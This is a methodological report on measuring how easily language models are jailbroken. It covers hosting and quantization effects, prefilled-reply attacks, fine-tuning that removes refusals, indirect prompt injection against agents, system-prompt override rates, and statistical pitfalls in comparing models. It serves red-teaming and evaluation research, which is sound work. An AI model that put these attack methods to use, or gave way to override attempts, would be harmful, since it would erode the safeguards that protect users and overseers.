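A hosted model can differ from a local copy with the same name. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a study of hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025, when 23 providers in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3.1. A provider may compress the weights, fine-tune them, add a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the sampling defaults or send requests to a related model. The service also changes over time. Some providers return an empty response marked as successful when a request fails, which a tester could mistake for a filter's block.

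Li, He and colleagues measured speed, price and compatibility, but not refusals. Their data show that hosts differ, not that the differences affect jailbreaks, and several of them work for the company whose platform supplied the data. There is less evidence on whether a model behaves differently across hosts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model as an agent through two hosts and recorded how often it missed a planted detail. It missed the detail in 61% of runs on one host and 42% on the other, but with about 50 runs per host, the margin of error on that 19-point difference is also about 19 points. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On encoded harmful requests, one service's "GPT-5 mini" had a harmfulness score of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the official version.

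Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, is the best-documented of these differences. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared compressed copies of three small chat models with the originals. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5 3B became less safe on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The model continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Another common 4-bit format changed neither model's results significantly, so researchers need to know which format a host uses as well as the number of bits.

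*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found larger changes. In 7 of 11 copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive. But shifts this large could explain an apparent difference between a filtered and an unfiltered service.

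A host can also save computation on a mixture-of-experts model by using fewer of its experts (the parts of the network that work on each token). In *SafeStart* (2026), cutting the number from eight to two raised ASR on plain harmful requests from 1.3% to 31.6%. However, 67 of the 147 responses newly judged unsafe were degenerate text, and a second judge found a rise of only 1.5 points, so the increase may mostly reflect less coherent output rather than less safe behavior.

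To isolate a host's filter, a researcher should therefore:

1. Choose one host, prevent automatic switching to others, and record the dates.
2. Use the same system prompt, sampling settings and response length for both copies. The level of reasoning must also match, since *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak.
3. Run the local copy in the host's own compressed format, if the host discloses it.
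4. Send harmless prompts to both copies many times and test whether the answers come from the same distribution.
5. Send the attacks to both copies and compare the overall ASRs.

If the two copies answer harmless prompts alike but differ on harmful ones, a safety layer is probably the reason. Differences on single prompts mean little, because in Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the judged result for 3% to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate.

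### Adding a filter to open weights

A researcher can also run open weights locally with and without an added filter, as Zhang and colleagues did. The amount by which the filter lowers the attack success rate is also how much a prompt-only attacker would gain if someone published a model that had relied on the filter and new hosts left the filter out.

The estimate applies only to that filter and those attacks. A closed developer may have a better filter, trained on its own traffic, in which case publishing the weights without it would lose more protection. The estimate also doesn't measure how often hosts leave filters out. *UniSAFE* (2026) found no sign of working filters in any of the open models it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. But whoever deploys an open model can add a filter, so this common practice could change.

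### Open and closed models from one developer

The GPT-OSS models are useful here because OpenAI trained them with methods similar to those for its closed reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares them with the closed model o4-mini on known jailbreaks. Subtracting its safety scores from 100% gives these ASRs:

| Type of request | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | o4-mini |
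|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Violence | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Sexual content | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The larger open model does about as well as o4-mini. This is good evidence that a developer can publish a model whose refusals are no weaker than those of its closed models. It is weaker evidence that the models are equally hard to jailbreak, because all the rates are so close to zero that a harder attack might reveal a difference. OpenAI also doesn't disclose o4-mini's size or say whether filters were active in this test.

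The handwritten poems succeeded 50% of the time against GPT-OSS 120B and 10% of the time against GPT-5, which came out the same week. With 20 poems, the margin of error on that 40-point gap is about 26 points. On the 1,200 converted requests, the gap was about 3 points (8.9% against 6.1%). GPT-OSS 120B was also one of the study's three judges, so it helped grade its own answers.

The open models were weaker than o4-mini at keeping to a system message when a user tried to override it. GPT-OSS 120B protected the text of its system message in 83.2% of tests, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that a system message may therefore be a less effective defence for GPT-OSS. This matters when comparing hosts, since some may rely on system messages for safety.

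### Attacks with and without access to the weights

A researcher can measure what access to the weights adds by attacking the same model twice, first with prompts alone and then using the weights. Part of Kaya's study does this on a small scale. At full precision, Qwen2.5 3B almost never complied with plain harmful requests. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of the reply, the model complied with 18.0% of the same requests according to an automated judge, and human labels suggest the true rate was considerably higher. The weights, requests and judge were the same, so the supplied tokens explain the difference.

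That is only a lower bound on what someone with the weights can do. Kaya notes that they can remove the safety training directly. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-OSS 120B before release, using extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most increase the effort required. If they are right, a determined attacker with the weights will reach an ASR close to 100% on every open model, and ASR alone can't be used to compare them. A study should instead report how many training examples and how much computation the attacker needed to reach a given ASR. It should also check that the modified model still gives competent answers.

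Weight access can also look useless if the attack uses it poorly, as the gradient-based search in *JailBound* did on Qwen2.5 32B. Anyone with the weights can still send prompts borrowed from another model, so the result for a weight holder should be the best from any of the attacks. The limit on effort should be the same with and without the weights.

### Does openness change how developers train?

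All four designs start from finished weights. But a developer may decide to publish a model before training it, and the decision could change how much it spends on safety. If w(1) stands for the weights a developer would train for open release and w(0) for those it would train for a closed service, this effect is

E[Y(w(1), 0, P)] − E[Y(w(0), 0, P)]

with no filter and the same prompts in both terms.

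Planning to release a model's weights could lead a developer to put either more or less effort into making it hard to jailbreak. A developer that can't patch a model after release has reason to prepare it more carefully. But refusals may not seem worth training if users can remove them, and a developer with no hosted service may face less pressure from customers.

OpenAI did some extra work on GPT-OSS because its weights were open. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned GPT-OSS 120B to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. This work measured what the model could do in an attacker's hands, but it did not make the model harder to jailbreak. OpenAI also removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data, but it used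 filters it had already built for GPT-4o, so this step may not have been a response to openness.

Comparing many open and closed models at one point in time can't show why one group is easier to jailbreak. Suppose the open models have an average ASR of 50% and the closed ones 30%, with filters off in both. Openness may have led developers to invest less in safety, or developers with small safety budgets may be more likely to release weights. Safety can also influence the decision to release: before releasing GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI checked that it stayed below the company's own thresholds for dangerous capability. Any of these could produce the same kind of gap, and adjusting for model size and release date would not distinguish between them.

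Developers that change their policy offer a better test. A researcher could compare the change in their models' ASR with the change over the same period at developers that kept theirs:

(after − before, developers that start publishing) − (after − before, developers that stay closed)

This removes fixed differences between developers, but it assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. A company usually changes its policy for a reason, such as a new strategy or budget, that could also affect safety training. OpenAI complicates the comparison because it published GPT-OSS while continuing to release closed models. Its internal records of safety data, computation and red-teaming hours for GPT-OSS and for the closed models of the same period would be more direct evidence than any ASR.

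## Comparing released models across developers

Most people who want to know why some models resist jailbreaks can't retrain a model or see a company's internal records. They can only compare released models from different developers, using each model's attack success rate (ASR) and whatever its developer has published about it. From these comparisons, they can predict which models will be resistant and rule out some simple explanations, but they can rarely tell which trait causes the resistance.

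### Two studies of capability that seem to disagree

In December 2025, AISI reported almost no relation between a model's capability and its robustness to attack, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a close relation, with capability accounting for more than four-fifths of the variation (R² = 0.83).

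AISI's figure comes from a competition it ran with Gray Swan in March and April 2025. According to their joint paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organizers replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behavior, against 19 models.

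Panfilov and colleagues used language models as attackers. They fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that the models would no longer refuse to help with an attack. These attackers tried to jailbreak 29 target models, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used four methods: PAIR; TAP, which extends PAIR; PAP, which relies on persuasion; and Crescendo, which works over several messages. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

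| | AISI and Gray Swan | Panfilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | An agent breaks the rules of its job | A model complies with one of 50 harmful requests |
| Attackers | People, whose successful attacks the organisers replayed | 22 language models |
| A model's score | Average success rate of the replayed attacks | Highest ASR that any attacker and method reached |
| Measure of capability | GPQA (hard science questions) | MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) |
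| Models | 19 leading models | 29 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3 |

Many of the competition's attacks were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the agent reads. These succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. To resist an indirect injection, a model has to recognise that instructions in a web page or log file have no authority, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. A weak relation between capability and this skill is therefore little evidence about how capability relates to jailbreak resistance.

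AISI's estimate is also imprecise. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and with 19 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, which at the upper end would mean an R² of 0.45. The joint paper calls the correlation "non-negligible" but discounts it because of particular pairs of models. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not much more robust. These pairs show that other factors affect robustness, but they don't rule out an effect of capability.

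R² also depends on how widely the models' capabilities vary. At an R² of 0.83, capability accounts for 4.9 times as much variance as everything else (0.83 / 0.17). If the models' capabilities were spread half as widely and nothing else changed, that ratio would fall to 1.2 and R² to 0.55. For R² to fall to 0.097, the spread would have to shrink to about a seventh of its original width. AISI's models probably did cover a narrower range, since all were leading models, but the range is unlikely to have been that much narrower.

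The attackers differed too. Panfilov and colleagues found that ASR depends on the gap between the attacker's capability and the target's. Their median curve across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and the scores are from MMLU-Pro. Their best attacker scored about 0.62, and they assume that a human attacker would score 0.898. For two targets, the curve predicts these ASRs:

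| Target's score | Best model as attacker | Human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 49% |

So the more capable target should be noticeably harder to jailbreak, even against human attackers. AISI's use of human attackers therefore doesn't explain why it found such a weak relation. The most likely explanation is a combination of the different outcome, the narrower range and the small number of models.

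### What the 600 pairs can show

The large number of attacker-target pairs mainly provides evidence about attackers. Panfilov and colleagues tested many attackers against each target, so the target's size, developer and safety training stayed the same across those comparisons. They found that more capable models were better attackers, and differences between targets can't explain this.

Their finding about targets is based on far less data. It uses one score per target, and they left four targets out of the fit, so the R² of 0.83 comes from 25 models. The most capable of these were closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies also invest heavily in safety training, so capability and safety training rise together in this sample.

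Panfilov and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They describe a jailbreak as a contest between the attacker's skill and the target's "defending capability", meaning how much safety tuning it has had. They use the MMLU-Pro score as a substitute for the amount of safety tuning because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use for it. The close fit shows that the score predicts ASR well, but not that making a model more capable would make it harder to jailbreak if its safety training stayed the same.

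The four omitted models are Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 8B, all much harder to jailbreak than expected from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was trained to refuse too readily and that Llama 3 8B's training included attacks. If so, these models are the study's best evidence that safety training can outweigh capability. Leaving them out is reasonable for describing the usual trend, but readers also need the R² for all 29 models.

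The researchers also used a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models to predict ASRs for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, and it predicted them well. This is better evidence than a close fit to the original data. But the test was fairly easy, because each target was more capable than every attacker, and the curve predicts low ASRs for nearly all such pairs.

AISI's result shows that choosing a more capable model in 2025 was not a reliable way to get an agent that resists prompt injection. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, showed that capability was a good predictor of resistance to automated jailbreaks, except in models with unusually heavy safety training.

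### Does developer effort explain the differences?

The competition data include no measure of developers' effort, so they can't on their own establish AISI's view that robustness depends mostly on effort. Robustness correlates weakly with capability, which leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. Effort may explain much of the rest, but so may release date, how a model handles instructions from tools, or which attacks the organisers happened to replay. Researchers could test AISI's view directly by recording the red-teaming hours or computation used for safety work on each model, then checking whether these predict robustness among equally capable models.

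AISI's other evidence is stronger, especially a comparison within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies says that AISI's experts needed about five hours to jailbreak the model for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's size, general capability, developer and access were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the roughly 30-fold difference. The obvious explanation is that the developer had built special defences for biology. However, AISI notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. The comparison also can't separate the effects of safety training and filters, since a developer can aim either at one category.

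The two systems released six months apart also support AISI's view, though they are only one pair. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second and had to invent a new attack. They had six more months of practice by then, which should have made the second system look easier to break than it was.

Davies also reports that recent models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. AISI found that open-weight models took very little time, about as little as poorly defended closed ones. The staff doing these tests had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards, so they knew more than most outsiders about what the companies had built. This evidence makes developer effort a better explanation than capability for the largest gaps, but it doesn't show which kind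 of effort works.

### A comparison of four developers

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares whole systems, tested through the developers' own services. FAR.AI built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 components such as role-play, fake authority and encoded text. It combined the components at random for 1,000 of the jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

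| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance or to errors by the judge, which wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks in a human-labelled sample. FAR.AI suggests that the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, but the leaderboard's four developers are too few to test it. If two of them shared a trait that had no effect on resistance, they would still be the two resistant ones one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two developers from four. FAR.AI also tested older models from three of the developers, but those add little evidence about traits that a developer's models have in common.

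A comparison between two versions of Grok is more informative. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This pattern fits a defence aimed at biology better than a general change such as greater size, which should have helped in the other areas too.

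FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the target's answers, so a determined attacker might still succeed where it recorded zeros. AISI reported in 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

### What seven models can show about size

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between model size and ASR, based on only seven open models that each received 250 attack prompts. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, so the data are consistent with both a strong protective effect of size and no effect. A study would need about 17 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.64, and these seven may not be fully independent because three are from the Llama family.

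The result also depends on what counts as harmful. The main judge sorted responses into several classes, including "harmful" and "partial", and the study counted both as successes.

| Model | Size | Harmful or partial | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% |
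| Gemma 2 | 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Counting only "harmful" responses changes the rank correlation between size and ASR from −0.64 to +0.32, which makes larger models look slightly easier to jailbreak. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The researchers say they chose the broader definition after the judge's results were available. They had not yet validated the judge against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm.

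### Adjusting for differences between developers

With enough models, an analyst can use regression to separate size from developer. One approach gives each model family its own starting level, called a family fixed effect:

ASR = a_f + b × log₁₀(size) + error

Here a_f is the level for family f, and b is the change in ASR for each tenfold increase in size. Because every family has its own level, b depends only on comparisons within families.

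Ten of the twelve models in Pal's data have published sizes. A single line fitted to all ten falls by 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. With family fixed effects, the fall is 27 points, but that figure depends on only six models, three from Llama and three from Qwen2.5. Gemma 2 2B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-V3 are each the only model from their family in the sample, so each one's fixed effect fits it exactly and it has no influence on b.

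Fixed effects remove only what a family's models share, so they don't correct for Pal running the small and large models differently. The measurements are also less reliable for weaker models. Agreement between the judge and a person, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

Fixed effects also make it impossible to estimate the effect of anything that is the same throughout a family. If all of a developer's models have open weights and similar safety training, the developer's fixed effect absorbs both. This is acceptable when the factor being studied varies within each group. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) studied how jailbreaking changes three models' answers about minds, using a regression with a fixed effect for each model and each question. It could estimate the effect of jailbreaking because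 it tested every model both with and without the jailbreak. The same regression couldn't estimate the effect of size, because each model has only one size.

A mixed model is a compromise that treats the families' levels as random draws from a common distribution, so families with a single model can still contribute to the estimate of b. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use one to predict benchmark scores for hundreds of models. It gives each family its own underlying abilities but assumes that size and training data have the same effects in all families. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, a guarantee that doesn't extend to adding more models to the same few families. They caution that the families are a convenient grouping and not a random sample of all possible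 families.

The main danger for jailbreak research is that a standard mixed model assumes the families' levels are unrelated to size. If developers with heavier safety training also make larger models, the assumption is false and size gets credit for their training. Analysts can check this by splitting size into two parts:

ASR = a + b_W × (x − x̄_f) + b_B × x̄_f + u_f + error

where x is a model's log size, x̄_f is its family's average and u_f is the family's random effect. The slope b_W compares models within a family, and b_B compares families with each other. In Pal's data, b_W is −27 and b_B is about −15. In the example with two developers at the start of the report, they were about +5 and −66. A large difference between the two slopes is a sign that something other than size separates the families.

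Mixed models are also useful for studying attacks on particular models. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) fits Bayesian mixed models that let the effects of language and prompt format differ between language models. It treats the language models as fixed effects, so its results apply only to the ones it tested. Bayesian mixed models need a prior on how much groups vary. With only a few developers, the data contain so little information about this variation that the prior can largely determine the estimate.

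### Counting developers as well as models

Models from one developer often share weaknesses. In the AISI and Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on one Claude model tended to work on another, and the same was true of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Such models are not independent pieces of evidence. For a trait that all of a developer's models share, n models are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where m is the average number of models per developer and ρ is the correlation between the ASRs of one developer's models. The competition had 22 models from eight developers, so m is 2.75. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 12 independent models.

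Analysts usually deal with this by clustering standard errors by developer, which widens the confidence intervals. But the standard method still makes them too narrow when there are few developers. A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time and refit the regression. If the slope changes sign when one developer is left out, the result depends on that developer's models.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

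A regression cannot adjust for a factor that nobody recorded. In jailbreak research, the most important unrecorded factor is the amount of safety training. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large an effect an unrecorded factor would need to have to explain the result.

Suppose a regression finds that models above 70B have an ASR 12 points lower than smaller models. If heavy safety training lowers ASR by g points, and a share p₁ of the large models and p₀ of the small ones had it, then size wrongly gets credit for

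g × (p₁ − p₀)

points. Controlled experiments can suggest a realistic value for g. When Chang and colleagues replaced one safety dataset with another, the average non-refusal rate of their models fell by 24 points. With g = 24, the whole 12-point gap would disappear if p₁ − p₀ were 0.5, for example if 75% of the large models and 25% of the small ones had heavy safety training. That is easy to believe, so the finding would be fragile. A gap of 30 points would be safer, because a factor worth 24 points couldn't explain all of it even if every large model and no small model had heavy safety training.

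A similar calculation works for correlations. To explain one away completely, a hidden factor's correlations with the two measured quantities must multiply to the observed correlation. Panfilov and colleagues' R² of 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91 between capability and resistance. A hidden factor would need a correlation of about 0.95 with each, which is implausibly high. But a weaker factor could still explain a lot. If safety training had a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.9 with resistance, adjusting for it would reduce the standardised slope on capability from 0.91 to

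(0.91 − 0.8 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.53

or by about 40%. This treats their curve as a straight line and takes the omission of four models for granted, so it is only a rough guide.

### Signs that a regression is misleading

When two traits rise together, a regression may predict well without separating their effects. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) met this problem in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, a study of ability in 52 open models. The correlation between log size and log amount of training data was 0.62. Among good fits, the estimated exponent for data varied tenfold while R² barely changed. A researcher who finds that a coefficient varies this widely between equally good fits should report the combined effect of size and data, or find models in which they vary separately.

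Another mistake is to control for a mediator. Suppose each tenfold increase in size adds 10 points to a capability score, each of those points lowers ASR by 1 point, and size also raises ASR by 3 points in other ways. A tenfold increase then lowers ASR by 7 points overall, but a regression that includes the capability score will show a rise of 3. An analyst should suspect this mistake when the coefficient on size shrinks sharply or changes sign after a benchmark score is added. The coefficient may still be correct with capability held fixed, but it no longer measures the total effect of making a model larger.

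Most samples consist of models that developers chose to release and that became popular enough to test. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used 92 open models to study how design choices relate to ability. They warn that developers' choices about which models to release probably affect such results, and that fashions in design change over time. They corrected for the fact that noisy results tend to look large, but note that nobody can correct for designs that developers never trained or reported. If a relation weakens or reverses when the sample includes a developer's less-used models, that is a sign of selection by popularity.

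Comparisons between older and newer models can mislead because developers train newer models against published jailbreaks. A fixed set of old attacks therefore makes newer models look more robust than they are. For this reason, FAR.AI rebuilt public jailbreaks instead of copying them. If newer models do much better on old attacks but hardly better on fresh ones, they have probably learned to resist only the old attacks. A newer model can also look less robust than it is. The organisers of the competition added o3 late, after attackers had practised on the other models, and warn that this may have inflated its ASR.

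The most convenient mistake is to exclude models after seeing the results, and it is easy to spot when the reason given is that a model didn't fit the trend. Panfilov and colleagues left the early Llama models out of the curve they used for forecasts because those models fit poorly. To their credit, they disclose this and discuss possible causes, but nobody could have used poor fit to identify those models in advance. A stronger analysis would exclude models by a trait recorded beforehand, such as training against attacks, and report the result with and without the excluded models.

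Regression is most useful for finding ideas to test. Liu and colleagues trained small models to check what their regression had suggested about training data, and the results mostly agreed. Hamidieh and colleagues trained models of two sizes on the data mixtures that their equations predicted would be best and worst for each of three tasks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, although in one it did slightly worse than an equal mixture. Both studies relied on published facts about training data. Few developers publish such facts about safety training, so a similar regression for jailbreak resistance would lack its most important variable.

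### Checking a published claim

A reader can check a claim about what makes released models resistant in this order:

1. **Outcome.** Find out what counted as a successful attack, and whether the study tested bare models or whole systems.
2. **Cause.** Check that the study measured the supposed cause. A weak result for one explanation is not evidence for another.
3. **Sample.** Count the developers and families, not just the models or prompts. For a claim about size, count only families with at least two sizes.
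4. **Exclusions.** Look for models, attacks or definitions of harm that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and for results without those choices.
5. **Adjustment.** See whether the result holds within families, and whether the regression controls for something that the supposed cause affects.
6. **Stability.** Look for results with one developer left out, with a second judge and with newer attacks.
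7. **Hidden causes.** Work out how large a difference in safety training would explain the result, and whether a difference that large is plausible.

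## Varying several factors in one experiment

A study that changes only one factor measures its effect only at the settings the other factors happened to have. Comparing released models can't show how the effect varies with those settings, because developers rarely release the necessary combinations, such as a large model with no safety training. A factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels, so it shows each factor's effect and how that effect depends on the other factors.

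### Why separate effects do not add up

Suppose a developer trains a small and a large model, each with and without safety data, and tests all four with a filter off and on. The attack success rates (ASRs) in this invented example are:

| Model | Safety data | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 80% | 16% |
| Large | None | 85% | 17% |
| Small | Full | 50% | 15% |
| Large | Full | 30% | 12% |

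A one-factor study would start from the small model with no safety data and no filter, which has an ASR of 80%, then change one thing at a time. More parameters raise ASR by 5 points, safety data lowers it by 30, and the filter lowers it by 64. If these effects added up, a system with all three changes would have an ASR of 80 + 5 − 30 − 64 = −9%, which is impossible; its actual ASR is 12%.

Undoing the finished system's changes one at a time errs in the other direction. ASR rises by 3 points with the smaller model, 5 without safety data and 18 without the filter. These add up to only 26 points, but the two systems differ by 68.

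The factors interact, so their effects can't simply be added. With the filter off, increasing model size raises ASR by 5 points without safety data but lowers it by 20 points with safety data. The filter blocks most of the attacks that safety data would have taught the model to refuse, so safety data lowers ASR by only 1 to 5 points when the filter is on. A tester who could attack only the filtered systems, with 100 prompts each, probably couldn't tell them apart and might conclude that neither size nor safety training matters.

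*aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within several families, then compared models that share a base but had different post-training. Safety improved little beyond about 4B parameters, and post-training seemed to matter most. But each comparison varied only one factor, and safety might level off at a different size under heavier safety training. Only a study that varies size and safety training together could test this.

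A factor's *main effect* is the average of its effects over all settings of the other factors. In the example, the main effect of size is

(5 − 20 + 1 − 3) / 4 = −4.25 points

The interaction between size and safety data is how much the effect of size changes when safety data is added. It is −20 − 5 = −25 points with the filter off and −3 − 1 = −4 points with it on. Some researchers halve this number, as does a review of medical trials, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), so readers need to check which convention a study uses.

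Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure effects. Without safety data, the filter lowers ASR by 64 points for the small model and 68 for the large one, but it cuts ASR to a fifth for both. The filter and size therefore interact in percentage points but not in ratios. The interaction between size and safety data remains on any scale, because adding safety data reverses the effect of size.

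### Dividing the credit

A company that moved from the first system to the last might want to know how much each change contributed to the 68-point fall. The answer depends on the order in which it counts the changes.

| Order of changes | Size | Safety data | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, safety data, filter | +5 | −55 | −18 |
| Size, filter, safety data | +5 | −5 | −68 |
| Safety data, size, filter | −20 | −30 | −18 |
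| Safety data, filter, size | −3 | −30 | −35 |
| Filter, size, safety data | +1 | −5 | −64 |
| Filter, safety data, size | −3 | −1 | −64 |
| Average | −2.5 | −21 | −44.5 |

Safety training accounts for either 55 points or 1 point, depending on the order in which the company makes its changes, and both figures are correct for the same eight systems. The figure is 55 if safety training comes after size and before the filter, and 1 if it comes after the filter and before size.

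Averaging each factor's contribution over all orders gives its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. These averages don't depend on any one order, and they still add up to the full 68 points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the same method to this problem in financial forecasting.

This method divides credit among the factors and doesn't predict the effect of changing one of them. It assigns size −2.5 points, but no system in the table would change by that amount if its developer made it larger. Enlarging a system with neither safety data nor a filter would raise its ASR by 5 points.

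The average also gives impossible orders the same weight as feasible ones. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) proposes averaging only over the feasible orders. A developer has to choose a model's size before training it to refuse, but can add a filter at any point. Averaging over the three remaining orders gives +3.7 points for size, −21.7 for safety data and −50 for the filter. Size now appears to raise the ASR instead of lowering it, although the measurements are the same. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) raises a similar objection for training in stages, where the plain average can credit a stage for its effect on a model that the real pipeline never produces. A study should therefore publish the ASR of every combination beside any such average.

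### Three sizes and four kinds of model

An early factorial experiment on real models came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, crossed three model sizes with four kinds of model:

- *Plain*: a language model with one example conversation in its prompt.
- *Prompted*: the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior.
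- *Rejection sampling*: the prompted model writes 16 responses, and a second model, the preference model, picks the two least harmful.
- *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback): training teaches the prompted model to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

The researchers assigned 324 crowdworkers to models at random, without telling them which model they had. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses.

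| Size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13B | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52B | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and a preference model scored the harmlessness of the model's worst response. By the harmlessness score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no trend. This is an interaction, since size helped only with RLHF. Models that used rejection sampling were the most resistant overall, though often by being evasive.

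Three sizes are too few to establish the trend. If size had no effect and the four kinds of model varied independently at random, the chance that at least one kind would become steadily more resistant across three sizes is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Three points also can't show whether a trend is straight or levels off. The thousands of attempts don't measure the variation between training runs.

Ganguli and colleagues also matched the size of the preference model to the size of the model being trained, so the 52B model was trained with a 52B preference model and the 2.7B model with a 2.7B one. Larger models may therefore have had better safety training. Training a small model with the large preference model would have separated the effect of model size from the effect of better safety training.

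RLHF also trains a model to score well with a preference model, and the harmlessness score came from a preference model. The apparent benefit of size could therefore partly reflect larger models learning to score well on this measure. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model, but those ratings are noisy, because people who reviewed the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

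### Newer experiments that cross two factors

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, crossed three sizes of Qwen3 with two methods of safety training. One method was ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the other was a curriculum that used the same kind of data but moved from easy to hard examples in three stages. They started from copies of the models whose makers had removed the refusals.

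| Size | Curriculum's advantage under attack | Curriculum's advantage on plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| 4B | 26–27 points | 13 points |
| 8B | 26–27 points | 29 points |

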